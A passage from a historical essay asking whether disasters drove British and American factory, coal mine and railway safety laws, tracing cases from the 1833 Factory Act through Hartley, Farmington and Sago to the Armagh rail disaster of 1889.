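On either count, these numbers were small compared with those from the coalfields. Raw puts reported factory deaths at about 45 a year up to 1867. Coal mining employed fewer people than the textile mills but killed about a thousand a year in the early 1850s. Parliament required fencing in factories six years before it sent inspectors down coal mines, so the number of deaths cannot explain that order.

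In 1856 Lord Campbell ruled in the Court of Queen's Bench that mill owners must obey the 1844 Act strictly. Later that year the owners' association got a bill through Parliament that confined the absolute duty to mill-gearing which women, young persons and children were liable to touch. For other mill-gearing, an owner who disagreed with an inspector could go to arbitration before someone skilled in building such machinery. Horner objected that engineers knew how machines worked but had never watched how people got hurt by them, and that engineers depended on mill owners for business. The inspectors also pointed out that the new law protected people who worked beside a shaft every day and knew the danger, but not the man sent up to it for an unusual job. They decided not to issue notices that would lead to arbitration.

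Raw judges that Dickens won the argument over fencing. Even if he did, Parliament narrowed the fencing duty within two years of the decision to enforce it, although the casualty reports were public, official and widely read. The victims died singly, in different towns, so MPs never had to respond to any single event.

The hours laws fared better, and Parliament gradually extended factory regulation to other trades, though again long after it had the evidence. In 1843 commissioners described children's work in many unregulated industries, most of which stayed unregulated for another twenty years. Meanwhile, inspectors found that some mills produced more in eleven hours than they had in twelve, and the cotton trade prospered under regulation. Several prominent opponents changed their minds. In 1867 Parliament extended the Acts to all other factories with fifty or more workers, and an 1878 Act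 widened the safety rules.

### Who wanted the Acts?

Hutchins and Harrison tell the story mainly as one of humanitarian and labour pressure, and there is plenty of evidence for that pressure. One petition for Peel's bill in April 1818 carried the names of 4,000 cotton workers from Stalybridge, according to Hansard's *Cotton Factories Bill*, and Oastler's campaign made factory children a national issue in the months before the 1833 commission. Workers had motives besides compassion. Sadler presented his bill as a protection for children and young persons "not being free agents", in the words of Hansard's *Factories Regulation Bill*, but many of the men who supported it expected their own hours to fall too, since a mill could not easily run without its children. People at a Leeds meeting in 1831 also hoped that a limit on hours would bring unemployed men back to work.

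The harder problem for this reading is that the campaigners did not get the law they asked for, which was a ten-hour limit for all young workers. The 1833 Act gave those over thirteen a twelve-hour day and relied on inspectors, as manufacturers had suggested. Parliament granted the ten-hour limit only in 1847. The campaign probably explains why the government had to act in 1833, but it explains much less of what the government did.

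The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the 1833 Act served the owners of large steam-powered mills. A water mill stopped when its stream ran low, and its owner made up the lost time by working very long days when the water returned. A daily limit on young workers' hours therefore hurt him more than it hurt a competitor with a steam engine. Lord Lascelles made the same point in 1818, when he warned the Commons that Peel's bill would give steam mills "a great superiority and advantage", and woollen manufacturers made the same complaint in 1831. According to Hansard, seven master manufacturers in Stockport signed a petition for the bill. In a later speech reproduced on The Peel Web, Ashley listed large mill owners who supported him, including one who was perhaps the biggest user of cotton in the Bury district.

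But some large owners supported regulation and others opposed it. The Manchester mill owners petitioned against the inquiry in 1818, and Philips, who fought the bill, was a partner in a factory with about a thousand workers. Parliament also eased the burden on water mills by letting them make up lost time, and the 1844 Act restricted this concession but kept it. Marvel's argument is even weaker for fencing. Owners complained that many mills would need miles of wooden casing, an expense that would have fallen heavily on the big steam-powered mills that, in Marvel's account, stood to profit from regulation.

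Clark Nardinelli, also an economist, argued in 1980 that better machinery and rising family incomes were already reducing child labour, and that the Acts at most sped up the change. Philips had told the Commons in 1818 that improved machines needed older workers. He also cited returns in which only 5½ per cent of some 31,000 cotton workers were ten or younger. In 1819 a former overlooker told the Lords that about one worker in five or six was under nine in the mills he knew. With estimates this far apart, it is hard to say whether child labour was falling before 1833, or how fast.

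The later figures are better, and they show a slight rise in the share of children. Hutchins and Harrison give children under thirteen as 5.9 per cent of textile workers in 1838, 6.1 per cent in 1850 and 6.6 per cent in 1856. The 1844 Act may have caused some of the rise, because it lowered the minimum age to eight and put children on half days, so a mill might need two children where it had used one. The figures suggest that machinery alone would not have removed children from the mills by mid-century, though they don't refute Nardinelli, whose case rests largely on the years before 1838.

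Marvel and Nardinelli do help explain why resistance was not stronger. Owners who already worked shorter hours, or needed fewer small children, would lose little from a limit and could gain from having it imposed on their competitors. Fencing machinery offered owners no such gain, and they successfully fought the requirement.

### The Act of 1974

Britain's present system dates from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which Eves calls "a great leap forward". By 1970 safety law was a tangle of separate statutes for factories, mines, offices and other workplaces, enforced by several inspectorates. The Labour government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, chairman of the National Coal Board. The committee was concerned mostly with routine deaths at work, which numbered about a thousand a year. Its 1972 report recommended replacing these statutes with general duties on all employers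 and creating a single national authority.

A Conservative government introduced a bill along these lines in January 1974 and lost office a few weeks later. Labour brought in its own version, which the Commons debated in April. On 1 June a chemical plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire exploded, killing 28 people, and the bill became law on 31 July. The committee had published its proposals two years before the explosion, but a list pairing the explosion with the Act would show a lag of two months.

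## Disaster inquiries: coal mine law in Britain and the United States

Coal mining supports the disaster explanation much better than Flixborough does. Explosions killed dozens or hundreds of people at once, coroners and commissioners investigated them, and a few mining laws dealt with the fault that an inquiry had just found. But someone still had to draft a bill and press for it, and mine owners usually got something taken out. How much an explosion contributed to a law depends on these intervening steps.

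### A lamp before a law

The explosion at Felling colliery in 1812 killed 92 people and led to the invention of a safety lamp. Buddle, the colliery manager, told the society formed in Sunderland that ventilation could do little more, and that scientists would have to find a way to make the gas harmless. A member of the society wrote to the chemist Humphry Davy, who visited the coalfield in autumn 1815 and soon afterwards produced a lamp whose flame burned inside wire gauze. The gauze let air in but prevented the flame from igniting the gas outside. Owners of gassy pits in the north adopted the lamp quickly, though no law required them to.

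Explosions continued after the safety lamp was introduced, though many people had expected them to stop. In 1829 Buddle told a Lords committee that more miners had died since the lamp came in than in an equal period before it. According to Boyd, the Commons committee of 1835 counted 447 deaths in the eighteen years before the lamp and 538 in the eighteen years after. Both figures are far too low, and output had grown, so they don't show that the lamp made any particular pit more dangerous. But the lamp let owners take out pillars of coal they would otherwise have left standing, so they used some of the extra safety to work more dangerous coal.

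While that committee was sitting, an explosion at Wallsend killed 102 men and boys. The committee sent for the coroner's papers but still recommended no legislation. Boyd says its report remained "almost unnoticed" on the library shelves.

### The Act of 1842

Parliament's first intervention came from an inquiry into child labour. In 1840 Ashley obtained a royal commission on children in mines and in other trades outside the Factory Acts. In 1842 the commissioners described fathers who took children of three or four underground, and women who crawled on all fours dragging tubs of coal by a belt and chain. Ashley's bill would have barred women, girls and boys under thirteen from the pits, ended the apprenticeship of pauper boys to miners, and provided for inspectors. One clause dealt directly with accidents by barring anyone under twenty-one from taking charge of the engines that lowered and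 raised the miners. The commissioners had found boys of about ten doing this work, sometimes with fatal results.

The report had caught the owners by surprise, but they soon organised. After meeting a deputation from the mining districts, Ashley lowered the minimum age for boys to ten. By the time the bill had passed the Lords, the minimum age for engine-minders was fifteen, and boys of ten could still be apprenticed for up to eight years. The Marquess of Londonderry, a large colliery owner, told the peers that some seams "required the employment of women". He also said he would tell any inspector, "You may go down the pit how you can", and that the inspector could then stay there. The Lords responded by requiring owners to provide inspectors with a way into the pit.

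The UK Parliament's *Mines and Collieries Act 1842* let an inspector enter a mine "at all Times and Seasons, by Day or by Night" and examine its works and machinery. On paper, this gave Britain underground inspection eight years before the Act usually credited with it. But Ashley himself had called such inspection impossible and unsafe, and the government instructed its one inspector, Hugh Tremenheere, not to go down the mines or deal with safety. He reported on schools, drink, wages and breaches of the ban on women working underground. In 1845, about 200 women were thought to be still working in Lancashire pits.

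### Explosions, petitions and the first mine inspectors

After the Haswell explosion of 1844, the miners' union sent its lawyer to the inquest and petitioned for a government inquiry. Ministers sent the geologist Charles Lyell and the physicist Michael Faraday. The two men proposed pipes to draw gas out of the goaves, the worked-out areas where it collected, and thought that educating miners would do more for safety than any system of inspection. A committee of mine owners replied that ten of eleven other great explosions in the district had happened in pits without goaves.

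The next commissioners, Henry de la Beche and Lyon Playfair, disagreed with Lyell and Faraday about inspection. They recommended it in 1846 and repeated the advice after an explosion at Ardsley killed 72 people. The miners' national association went much further in an 1847 petition, asking for inspectors who would license every mine and for fines of at least £100 for disobeying them, to be paid to the families of the dead. Thomas Duncombe, a radical MP, brought in bills based on the miners' demands. Another of his bills would have made it a felony to use a naked light where gas was known to be present, but the Commons rejected it by 33 votes to 23.

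The Home Secretary, George Grey, objected that inspectors with real powers would take over responsibility that belonged to the owners. The objection had some merit, since a manager could have escaped blame for an explosion by pointing to a clean inspection. It also suited owners, because it meant that inspectors should never give them orders.

In January 1849 an explosion at Darley Main, near Barnsley, killed 75 people. The official in charge of ventilation there could barely read and could not write. Investigators had found the same at other pits, and Gillian's (1967) study of colliery children, *The effect of industrial legislation on the social and educational condition*, traces the demand for schooling clauses in mining law to these findings. The Darley Main jury asked for government inspection. In June the Lords set up a committee, which examined 39 witnesses and reported by August.

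By then many owners were willing to accept a mild form of inspection. George Elliot, who managed mines in Durham, told the committee that inspection might bring other coalfields up to Durham's standard. At a meeting in the Wigan district, fourteen of fifteen owners voted for it, on the understanding that inspectors would only examine and suggest. The committee recommended inspectors with "no direct powers beyond those of entering and examining mines".

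Parliament followed that advice in 1850. An inspector who found a danger could point it out to the manager and, if the manager did nothing, report it to the Home Secretary. Four inspectors covered about 1,200 collieries in England and Wales alone, and they visited most mines only after someone had died there. At Bent Grange colliery, near Oldham, the inspector thought conditions so dangerous that he urged the owner to stop work and dared not suggest anything else.

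Darley Main probably helps explain why the Lords committee met in 1849. It explains much less about the law, since officials had been recommending inspection for years and the miners had already petitioned for a stronger version. Parliament passed roughly what the owners would accept.

### Hartley and the Oaks

Hartley colliery in Northumberland had a single shaft, divided by a wooden partition. Fresh air went down one side and foul air came up the other, beside the pumps. On 16 January 1862 the cast-iron beam of the pumping engine snapped, and about twenty tons of it fell down the shaft, tearing out the partition and loosening the walls. The debris blocked the only way out. Rescuers worked in great danger to clear it, but by the time they broke through, all 204 men and boys underground had suffocated.

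Officials had long known about this weakness. The 1835 committee had condemned wooden partitions in ventilating shafts, and after an explosion at Jarrow in 1845, Playfair criticised the use of a single pit at large collieries. S. K. Blackwell, a government commissioner who became one of the first mine inspectors, wrote of the "strong necessity for two independent shafts in all coal mines" in a report laid before Parliament in May 1850. He was thinking of explosions, which blew down partitions and cut off the air, but a second shaft would also have given the Hartley men another way out.

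After the accident, the Home Secretary asked the inspectors which mines had only one shaft, and all of them recommended a second exit. A petition from Durham showed that most owners and managers there agreed. The government introduced a short bill in June, and it passed that summer without opposition, though it gave existing mines plenty of time to comply. Some people did argue from past statistics that such an accident was unlikely to happen again. Hartley is the best British case for the disaster explanation because a second exit would have made the accident survivable, and Parliament required one within months, after the remedy had been on record for almost twelve years.

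The Oaks explosion of December 1866 killed far more people, and the Act associated with it took until August 1872. The first explosion killed 334 miners, and further explosions the next day killed 27 volunteers who had gone down to help. The Home Secretary referred the official reports to a Commons committee that was already considering miners' petitions. The committee reported in July 1867, too late for Parliament to act that session. In May 1868 an MP moved for a royal commission on mining disasters, but the debate ended because too few members were present to continue it.

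The law was delayed partly because it was not obvious what rule should follow from the Oaks explosion. The pit had a reputation for good ventilation, a leading engineer managed it, and the jury could not say what had ignited the gas. The delay also arose because the proposed law had grown to cover almost everything in dispute between owners and miners, including boys' ages and schooling, and how to weigh the coal on which miners' pay depended. Henry Bruce, Home Secretary from 1868, introduced bills in 1869, 1870 and 1871, and each ran out of parliamentary time while both sides sent deputations to change it.

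The bargaining removed one measure that might have limited deaths in another disaster like the Oaks. The committee had proposed dividing large mines into districts with separate air supplies and no more than 100 people in each. Bruce included a version in 1869 but dropped it in 1870 after the owners' Mining Association objected. The minimum age for boys underground fell from twelve in the first bill to ten in the Act. Miners also wanted many more inspectors, including some men with lower qualifications, but did not get them. Adequate ventilation was required only as far as was "reasonably practicable".

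But the long campaign also helped bring in certificates of competence, which mine managers needed from 1873. Miners had asked for these for years, and inquests had produced good evidence for them. An official who had supervised a Welsh pit for seven or eight years told one inquest in 1861, "I cannot read, write, or speak English." Bruce said in 1871 that government interference in the choice of managers would be "far more dangerous than advantageous", but a year later he put certificates in his bill. Managers meeting at Oldham suggested renaming it "A Bill for inflicting severe penalties upon managers and owners".

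The owners also warned about cost. When coal prices soared in 1873, a royal commission examined whether the Act was responsible. One inspector estimated its cost at eightpence a ton, and others gave lower figures. Some witnesses attributed a larger increase to the limits on boys' hours, but there was strong evidence that miners had begun shortening their working day before the Act passed. Boyd concluded that the Act had not added much to the price.

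### American laws without penalties

Seven years after the Hartley accident, a similar one happened in Pennsylvania. In September 1869 fire destroyed the wooden building over the only shaft of the Avondale colliery, and 110 men and boys died. The state's law of 1870 required a second exit and provided for inspectors in its anthracite mines. Both measures had precedents. Britain had adopted the two-exit rule in 1862, and in the spring of 1869 Pennsylvania had passed an inspection law, but it applied only to Schuylkill County and so did not cover Avondale. The fire led the legislature to extend similar protection to other miners.

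Congress left coal mining almost entirely to the states for another forty years. Its 1891 law, which set minimum ventilation standards and barred children under twelve from working underground, applied only in the territories.

The Monongah explosion of December 1907, the worst mining disaster in American history, did not bring a new law in West Virginia, where it happened. The state had revised its mining law that February, after a commission of miners and mine owners drafted a bill. J. Davitt McAteer, a former head of MSHA, writes in the West Virginia Encyclopedia that the legislature rejected every mine safety bill proposed in 1908 and passed no major one for seven years. The disaster explanation predicts the opposite order, with legislators acting after the explosion rather than before it.

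Congress responded slowly, creating the Bureau of Mines in 1910, after another disaster, the Cherry mine fire in Illinois. President Theodore Roosevelt had asked in 1908 for an agency to investigate accidents, teach prevention and do research, and the Bureau could do little more. McAteer reports a suspicion at the time that supporters of federal action cared less about miners than about preventing state laws that would put local mines at a disadvantage. An operator in a strict state had reason to want the same rules for his competitors, as some British mill owners had in 1833, but the Bureau had no power to make rules.

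The inspectors allowed into mines in 1941 could only advise. That became a political problem in March 1947, when an explosion at Centralia, Illinois, killed 111 miners. The federal government was formally running the mines at the time because it had seized them during a strike the year before. John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers, accused the Interior Secretary, Julius Krug, of failing to enforce the safety rules, demanded his dismissal and called the miners out. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015) recounts that President Truman suspected Lewis of using the deaths to get round a court order against a strike already planned for April. Lewis may well have wanted both safer mines and a way round the order. Whatever his motives, the walkout led Krug to keep 518 mines closed for inspection even after it ended.

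Congress then passed the first federal safety standards for coal mines in the states. MSHA notes that they had no enforcement provisions and expired after a year.

In December 1951 an explosion at the Orient No. 2 mine in West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 people. The next month Truman (1952) wrote to the leaders of both houses, urging them to act on bills already before Congress. Senator Matthew Neely of West Virginia and Representative Melvin Price of Illinois had introduced bills. Congress passed a law in July 1952. *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act* calls the law a compromise and traces it to the Centralia and West Frankfort disasters together.

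When Truman signed the Act, he issued a statement listing its defects (Truman Library, 1952). Mines with fewer than fifteen men underground were exempt, however dangerous they were. Operators could keep using hazardous electrical equipment and faulty ventilation for years, although these had caused most of the recent disasters. Appeals were so complicated that he doubted anyone could enforce the Act effectively. The Act dealt only with explosions, fires, floods and accidents to the trains and hoists that carried miners. Major disasters from these causes accounted for about 7 per cent of coal mining deaths over the previous twenty years.

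This last limit shows that disasters can narrow a law as well as help it pass. James Hyslop, the president of the Hanna Coal Company, argued that about 90 per cent of the thousand or so miners killed each year died in ordinary accidents, in which the individual usually played an important part, while disasters were preventable and almost never the fault of an individual workman. The Cry Wolf Project's *Coal Mine Safety Act of 1952 Quotes* also records Thomas Werdel, a California congressman, comparing the proposed inspectors to the police of Germany and Russia. Hyslop's argument was more useful to the industry, which could accept federal control over the accidents that made headlines and leave roof falls, the largest cause of death, to the states and the miners themselves. But a miner under a badly supported roof often had little more control over the danger than one in a gas explosion. According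 to Boyd, the mine manager George Elliot reported in the 1870s that, for the same output, roof falls killed less than half as many miners in the north of England, where owners put up the props, as in South Wales, where they left propping to the men.

### Farmington and the strike of 1969

Congress closed the small-mine exemption in 1966 without a disaster on the scale of West Frankfort to prompt it. *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining* (Henderson, 1977) suggests that the law passed because safety rules helped the United Mine Workers and the large unionised companies get rid of cheaper competitors, rather than out of concern for safety. The union and these companies both lobbied for the laws of 1966 and 1969, and the 1966 law drove many small mines, most of them non-union, out of business.

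This is plausible for 1966. However, Truman had asked for the same change in 1952 because many small mines were dangerous, and a rule can protect miners while also helping their employers' competitors. It is less plausible for 1969, because the miners who did most to win that law were defying the union's leaders.

People across the country watched the aftermath of the November 1968 Farmington explosion on television. Ken Hechler, then a West Virginia congressman, gives a participant's account in the West Virginia Encyclopedia's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Legislation*. He paid for the widows and hundreds of miners to travel to Washington. Three doctors, I. E. Buff, Donald Rasmussen and Hawey Wells, held rallies across the coalfields about black lung and testified to Congress. In the spring of 1969, about 40,000 West Virginia miners walked out without their union's permission to demand health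 and safety laws. That year the state let miners claim compensation for black lung. David Finnegan, in Hechler's office, and Gary Sellers, who worked for the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, helped draft the federal bill and lobbied for it.

The operators said that stricter rules would make the industry uncompetitive, and Henderson found that the 1969 Act did make coal significantly more expensive to produce. Congress passed the Act despite their objections, and it went much further than the 1952 law. MSHA's *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969* lists four inspections a year for every underground mine, fines for all violations and criminal penalties for wilful ones. The Act also limited coal dust and provided federal benefits to miners with black lung.

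The Farmington explosion could explain the law's rules on methane and electrical sparks, but not its compensation for a disease that takes years to develop. Doctors and strikers put black lung into the law, and without them Farmington might have produced another law like that of 1952. It is harder to say what they would have achieved without Farmington. Miners had been dying of black lung for decades, but the disease had never attracted the kind of attention in Washington that the explosion did. In 1969 organised miners seem to have used that attention to ask for things that had little to do with the explosion.

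President Nixon called the Act "a crucially needed step forward" when he signed it. Hechler remembered him as reluctant, critical of the black lung provisions, and willing to let his appointees weaken enforcement.

Most other workers got a federal safety law a year later, in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of December 1970. In an early speech on the Act, Theodore Schoenborn said that it applied to every employer affecting commerce whom no other federal safety law covered, so coal mines stayed under their own statute. No single accident prompted the 1970 Act. President Johnson had proposed a general workplace safety bill in January 1968, ten months before the Farmington disaster, but Congress did not pass it. The coal Act gave supporters of the revived bill a recent precedent, which may have helped.

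### Disasters that brought no law

In March 1976 two explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 26 people, and Congress strengthened the law the following year. The 1977 Act moved enforcement from the Interior Department, which also promoted mining, to the Labor Department. The Interior Secretary had already taken inspection away from the Bureau of Mines in 1973 because of the apparent conflict between enforcing safety and developing mineral resources. The Act also required training and rescue teams, gave miners who reported dangers more protection from retaliation, and brought metal mines under the same statute as coal. A fire at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho had killed 91 miners in 1972, more than three times as many as died at Scotia, but no new law followed until 1977.

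In December 1984 a fire at the Wilberg coal mine in Utah killed 27 people, one more than died at Scotia, but Congress passed no new mine safety law. Daniel Curran, in *Dead laws for dead men* (1993), argues that disasters lead to legislation only when economic and political conditions are right. In the 1980s mines were producing more coal with fewer workers, and the Reagan administration was hostile to unions and regulation. The comparison with Scotia supports him, since two disasters of almost the same size had different results.

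Curran makes the larger claim that federal laws did little to change conditions in the mines. He argues that a statute stays open to interpretation while it is in force, so an agency's work can change completely with the economy and the government of the day, without any change to the text. In an early example, the British Act of 1842 gave an inspector the right to enter mines, but he was instructed not to go down them. Curran's claim that federal laws did little is harder to accept in full, because the risk to American miners fell enormously over the century, and Hechler credits the 1969 Act with nearly ending the long series of disasters. Machinery and the closure of dangerous mines could account for part of that improvement, so the trend alone is not enough to support either man's judgment.

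By the 1990s, safer mines had made strong mine safety laws harder to defend politically. *The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977*, an article in the *West Virginia Law Review*, repeats the old view that dead miners make the best lobbyists, and argues that once disasters are rare, some people start to think they no longer need a strong statute.

Five years before the Sago explosion of January 2006, the incoming Bush administration dropped a draft rule that would have given miners more emergency oxygen, according to History News Network. Twelve men survived the explosion and barricaded themselves in. Four of their breathing devices did not work properly, and the others held about an hour's oxygen. Rescuers took 42 hours to reach them, and eleven died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Later that month, fire trapped 72 miners in a Canadian potash mine. They waited in a sealed room stocked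 with oxygen, food and water, and all came out unhurt.

Other fatal accidents followed, including an explosion in Kentucky that killed five men in May. By the time President George W. Bush signed the new Act in June, 33 American miners had died that year, according to The Northern Miner's *Major overhaul of Miner Act*. The Act required operators of underground coal mines to have an emergency plan for each mine, including air for trapped miners, and to report accidents promptly. International Coal News reported that the union and the main industry association both supported it. Like the two-shaft law after Hartley, the Act dealt with a narrow and visible failure that already had a remedy, and the owners didn't fight it.

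The Upper Big Branch explosion in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, more than twice as many as Sago. Supporters of a broader bill in Congress named it after Senator Robert Byrd. It would have toughened penalties and strengthened protection for miners who reported dangers. The industry association opposed this bill, and opponents argued that regulators should use the powers they already had. In December the bill won a majority in the House but not the two-thirds it needed under the procedure its supporters had chosen. Congress has passed no comparable law since.

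Regulators have acted even more slowly on dust. In 1974 federal researchers recommended a limit of 50 micrograms of silica dust per cubic metre of air, because breathing it scars the lungs. MSHA adopted that limit for mines in April 2024. A year later, days before coal operators had to comply, a federal appeals court put the rule on hold.

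## Accident investigations: railway safety law in Britain and the United States

Parliament provided for railway inspectors in 1840, ten years before coal mines got inspectors with safety duties. The railway inspectors examined new lines and soon began investigating accidents too. In their reports, they explained how each accident had happened and usually recommended a way to prevent another. These reports make it unusually easy to establish who knew about a danger on the railways, when they knew, and who declined to act.

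### Inspecting lines before they opened

The Act of 1840 required companies to give the Board of Trade, the department responsible for railways, a month's notice before opening a line, and let the Board appoint inspectors. No single accident prompted the Act. According to Hansard, eleven days before the bill became law, one MP complained that the House had never properly discussed its principle. Another wanted a promise that no one with railway connections would become an inspector. The minister, Henry Labouchere, would rule out only people who still had such connections.

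In the last five months of 1840, 28 accidents killed 22 people and injured 131, according to the official report reproduced in The Peel Web's *Railway accidents*. Labouchere responded with a bill that would have let the Board enforce safety precautions on any line. His officials wanted the government to stay out of unsettled engineering questions, such as whether an engine should have four wheels or six, but to enforce precautions that the best companies had already proved. Signal colours were one example. Most lines used a red light for danger but some used another colour, so a driver who changed employers could misread a warning.

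A Commons committee decided against the wider powers, and the next year's figures seemed to justify that decision. In all of 1841 there were 29 accidents and 24 deaths. Rear-end collisions fell from 17 in eight months to five in the next nine months. The Board's officials attributed much of this improvement to companies taking their advice on signals, lamps and timetables. The officials were judging their own work, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

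William Gladstone, by then a minister at the Board, asked for less in 1842. Under the *Railway Regulation Act 1842*, the Board could postpone the opening of a line for a month at a time if an inspector reported that it was dangerous, and a company that opened anyway faced a fine of £20 a day. Companies also had 48 hours to report any accident that seriously injured a member of the public. The radical MP Thomas Wakley thought this far too weak. According to Hansard, he predicted that the House would find an effective remedy "when three or four lords had lost their lives".

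The power to postpone an opening is closer to an anticipatory rule than anything in the early factory or mining laws, because the inspector acted before any passenger had used the line. But it anticipated danger on each new railway by drawing on accidents that had already happened on others. Passengers had been travelling behind steam engines for well over a decade when the power was introduced, and some had died. Lord Stanley had also told the Commons in 1841 of a report that one company had opened its line against official advice. Gladstone defended his new powers by saying that experience had shown they were necessary.

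Once a line was open, the Board could not make the company change anything. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* gave inspectors formal powers to investigate accidents but denied them "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company".

### Block signalling, interlocking and automatic brakes

The inspectors' reports repeatedly made three recommendations. One was the block system, which keeps trains apart by distance. On older lines, staff waited a fixed number of minutes after one train left before sending the next, without knowing whether the first had broken down round a bend. The block system divides the line into sections, and a signalman lets a train into a section only after the signalman at the far end has telegraphed that the previous train has left it. An MP was already asking for such a rule in 1851.

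Interlocking protects against a signalman's mistakes. In the signal box, metal bars connect the levers for the signals with the levers for the points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. The bars prevent the signalman from setting a signal to "clear" while the points are set wrongly or while another signal is clear for a train to cross the same track.

A continuous brake works on the whole train, whereas older trains had brakes only on the engine and in the guards' vans. In the simple vacuum brake, the driver sucked air out of a pipe running the length of the train, and the vacuum pulled the brakes on. If the train broke in two, air rushed into the pipe and the brakes came off. In an automatic brake, the vacuum (or compressed air, in some designs) holds the brakes off while the train is running, so a broken pipe puts them on in both parts of the train.

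### Thirty years of advice

The Board first told companies in 1858 that most trains had too little brake power. Between 1870 and 1876 its officials investigated 1,234 accidents and judged that better brakes could have prevented 952 of them or made them less severe. In 1877 a royal commission recommended a law requiring every train to be able to stop within 500 yards. On 30 August that year the Board sent the companies a circular listing the requirements for an adequate brake and urged them to agree on one that met them. One requirement was that the brake apply itself if the train divided.

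Few railway companies fitted brakes that met the Board of Trade's conditions. The London and North Western carried about a tenth of all passenger traffic. In an 1879 Commons speech recorded in Hansard, the MP William Baxter said that the company had fitted 600 sets of brakes since the Board began sending circulars, and that none of them met the conditions. The company's chairman said that no man in his senses would risk a train with a self-acting brake, and that Parliament would not dare to impose one. Baxter had also heard that some companies had stopped fitting brakes altogether because they expected legislation, so the threat of a law may have delayed the remedy.

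Colonel Makins, who was connected with a railway company, argued against compulsion. He said that four or five brakes on the market claimed to meet the conditions, and that even the best sometimes failed. His company would have to spend up to £80,000 fitting one, plus several thousand pounds a year on upkeep, and might have to pay again if it chose badly. Manufacturers might also double their prices once the law forced companies to buy. These objections were reasonable in 1879 but much weaker ten years later, when some British lines had run automatic brakes for years and one of them, the Brighton company, had published a list of the serious accidents they had prevented.

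Liability costs put little pressure on the companies. Francis Channing, the MP who took up the cause in the 1880s, calculated that compensation for injuries cost them at most a halfpenny for each mile a train ran, out of running costs of at least thirty pence. In an earlier disaster, at Penistone in Yorkshire in 1884, a train with a non-automatic vacuum brake crashed, killing 24 people. The government introduced a railway bill with wider safety powers that year, but Parliament did not pass it.

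Channing introduced his own bills in 1886 and 1888. On 8 May 1888 Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the President of the Board of Trade, promised to legislate, but six weeks later he had "no hope" of introducing a bill that session. When Channing asked again on 5 March 1889, the minister replied, according to Hansard, that "other subjects must have precedence of this".

### Armagh, 12 June 1889

Fourteen weeks later, a Sunday school excursion left Armagh for the seaside at Warrenpoint. The official investigator, Major-General C. S. Hutchinson, reconstructed what happened in a report transcribed in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002). The railway's depot at Dundalk had sent an engine for a train of thirteen vehicles, but so many people came that the train had fifteen. Thomas McGrath, a driver with two years' experience who had never driven on that line, objected at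 first, then decided he could manage. He turned down help from the engine of the next train.

The line climbed for about three miles out of Armagh. The train kept slowing as it climbed and stopped about two hundred yards from the top. A company clerk named Elliott, who was in charge of the excursion, decided to divide the train. The engine would take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten.

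The train had a continuous brake, but not an automatic one, so when an assistant guard disconnected the pipes, only a hand brake in the last carriage and some stones under the wheels held the ten rear vehicles, full of passengers, on the hill. McGrath let the engine roll back a foot or so to get started. The front part of the train bumped the rear part, and the wheels crushed the stones. The guard and two passengers tried to tighten the hand brake while Elliott and others pushed more stones under the wheels. The carriages kept moving, and many of their doors were locked to stop children opening them.

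The regular 10.35 train was already on its way up. The line separated trains by time intervals, so staff had sent this train about twenty minutes after the excursion. Its driver saw the runaway carriages and had slowed to about five miles an hour when they hit his engine at about forty. The collision destroyed the last three vehicles of the excursion and threw the wreckage down a 46-foot embankment.

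Hutchinson counted 78 dead, 22 of them fifteen or younger, and 260 injured. He was writing less than four weeks after the accident, so later deaths might explain why a local history linked from *Details of the Railway Fatal Accident* gives 80 dead. The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* gives 88, and reports that six railway officials faced charges but none was convicted.

Hutchinson blamed people before equipment. He repeated the journey with the same engine, a similar load and an experienced driver, and the train reached the top without difficulty. When he divided the train, the hand brake alone held the ten rear carriages, even when the engine bumped them. He concluded that on the day the guard had not fully applied the brake, or a passenger had meddled with it, and that Elliott should have checked. A company could have read this as a case for better discipline, but Hutchinson also found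 that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision, because it would have gripped the wheels as soon as the pipes parted. Block working would have kept the second train at Armagh station and made the crash much less severe.

### Seventy-nine days

Six days after the accident, Channing reminded the Commons of the 1877 circular, the advice in inspectors' reports on hundreds of accidents since then, and the promised legislation. He said that 18 per cent of the rolling stock on English lines still had no continuous brake and another 22 per cent had brakes that did not meet the Board's conditions. Hicks Beach accepted the figures and, according to Hansard, said he would consider legislating that session if Hutchinson's report showed that an automatic brake would have made the difference.

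Hutchinson signed his report on 8 July, and the minister presented a bill a week later. That day he also confirmed that the Armagh company used block working on only 23 of its 518 miles of line and had no engine or carriage with a satisfactory brake.

Even so, the bill nearly failed. Besides signals and brakes, it covered safer couplings and the replacement of dangerous level crossings with bridges. Hansard records that on 23 July Hicks Beach reported "very large and persistent opposition" to the coupling proposals. He offered to remove them, but one MP objected to the second reading, which was enough to postpone it. Two days later the leader of the House said the bill "must take its chance". Hicks Beach withdrew it and on 30 July introduced a shorter one without the clauses that had drawn most opposition. During the main debate, on 2 August, someone questioned whether the forty MPs needed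 for a quorum were present, and a count found exactly forty. The bill became law on 30 August, exactly twelve years after the brake circular.

Under the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, the Board could order any passenger line to adopt the block system, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes by a set date. The Act also let companies borrow to pay for the work. Enforcement took longer, and in August 1890 the Board still had not made the brake order for one Irish company, apparently the one that owned the Armagh line. The companies eventually complied, and a history quoted by The Irish Times says that serious accidents from inadequate brakes then stopped.

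The Armagh collision meets the test for a trigger. In March 1889 the minister, Hicks Beach, had refused to give the subject priority, and without the collision he would have had little reason to change his mind before the summer. But the collision contributed almost nothing to the content of the law. The brake requirements came from the 1877 circular, and Channing and the 1884 government had already put the main powers into bills. Hicks Beach needed only weeks to pass the law because others had spent years preparing it, and he still had to drop whatever his opponents would not let through before the session ended.

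### The men between the buffers

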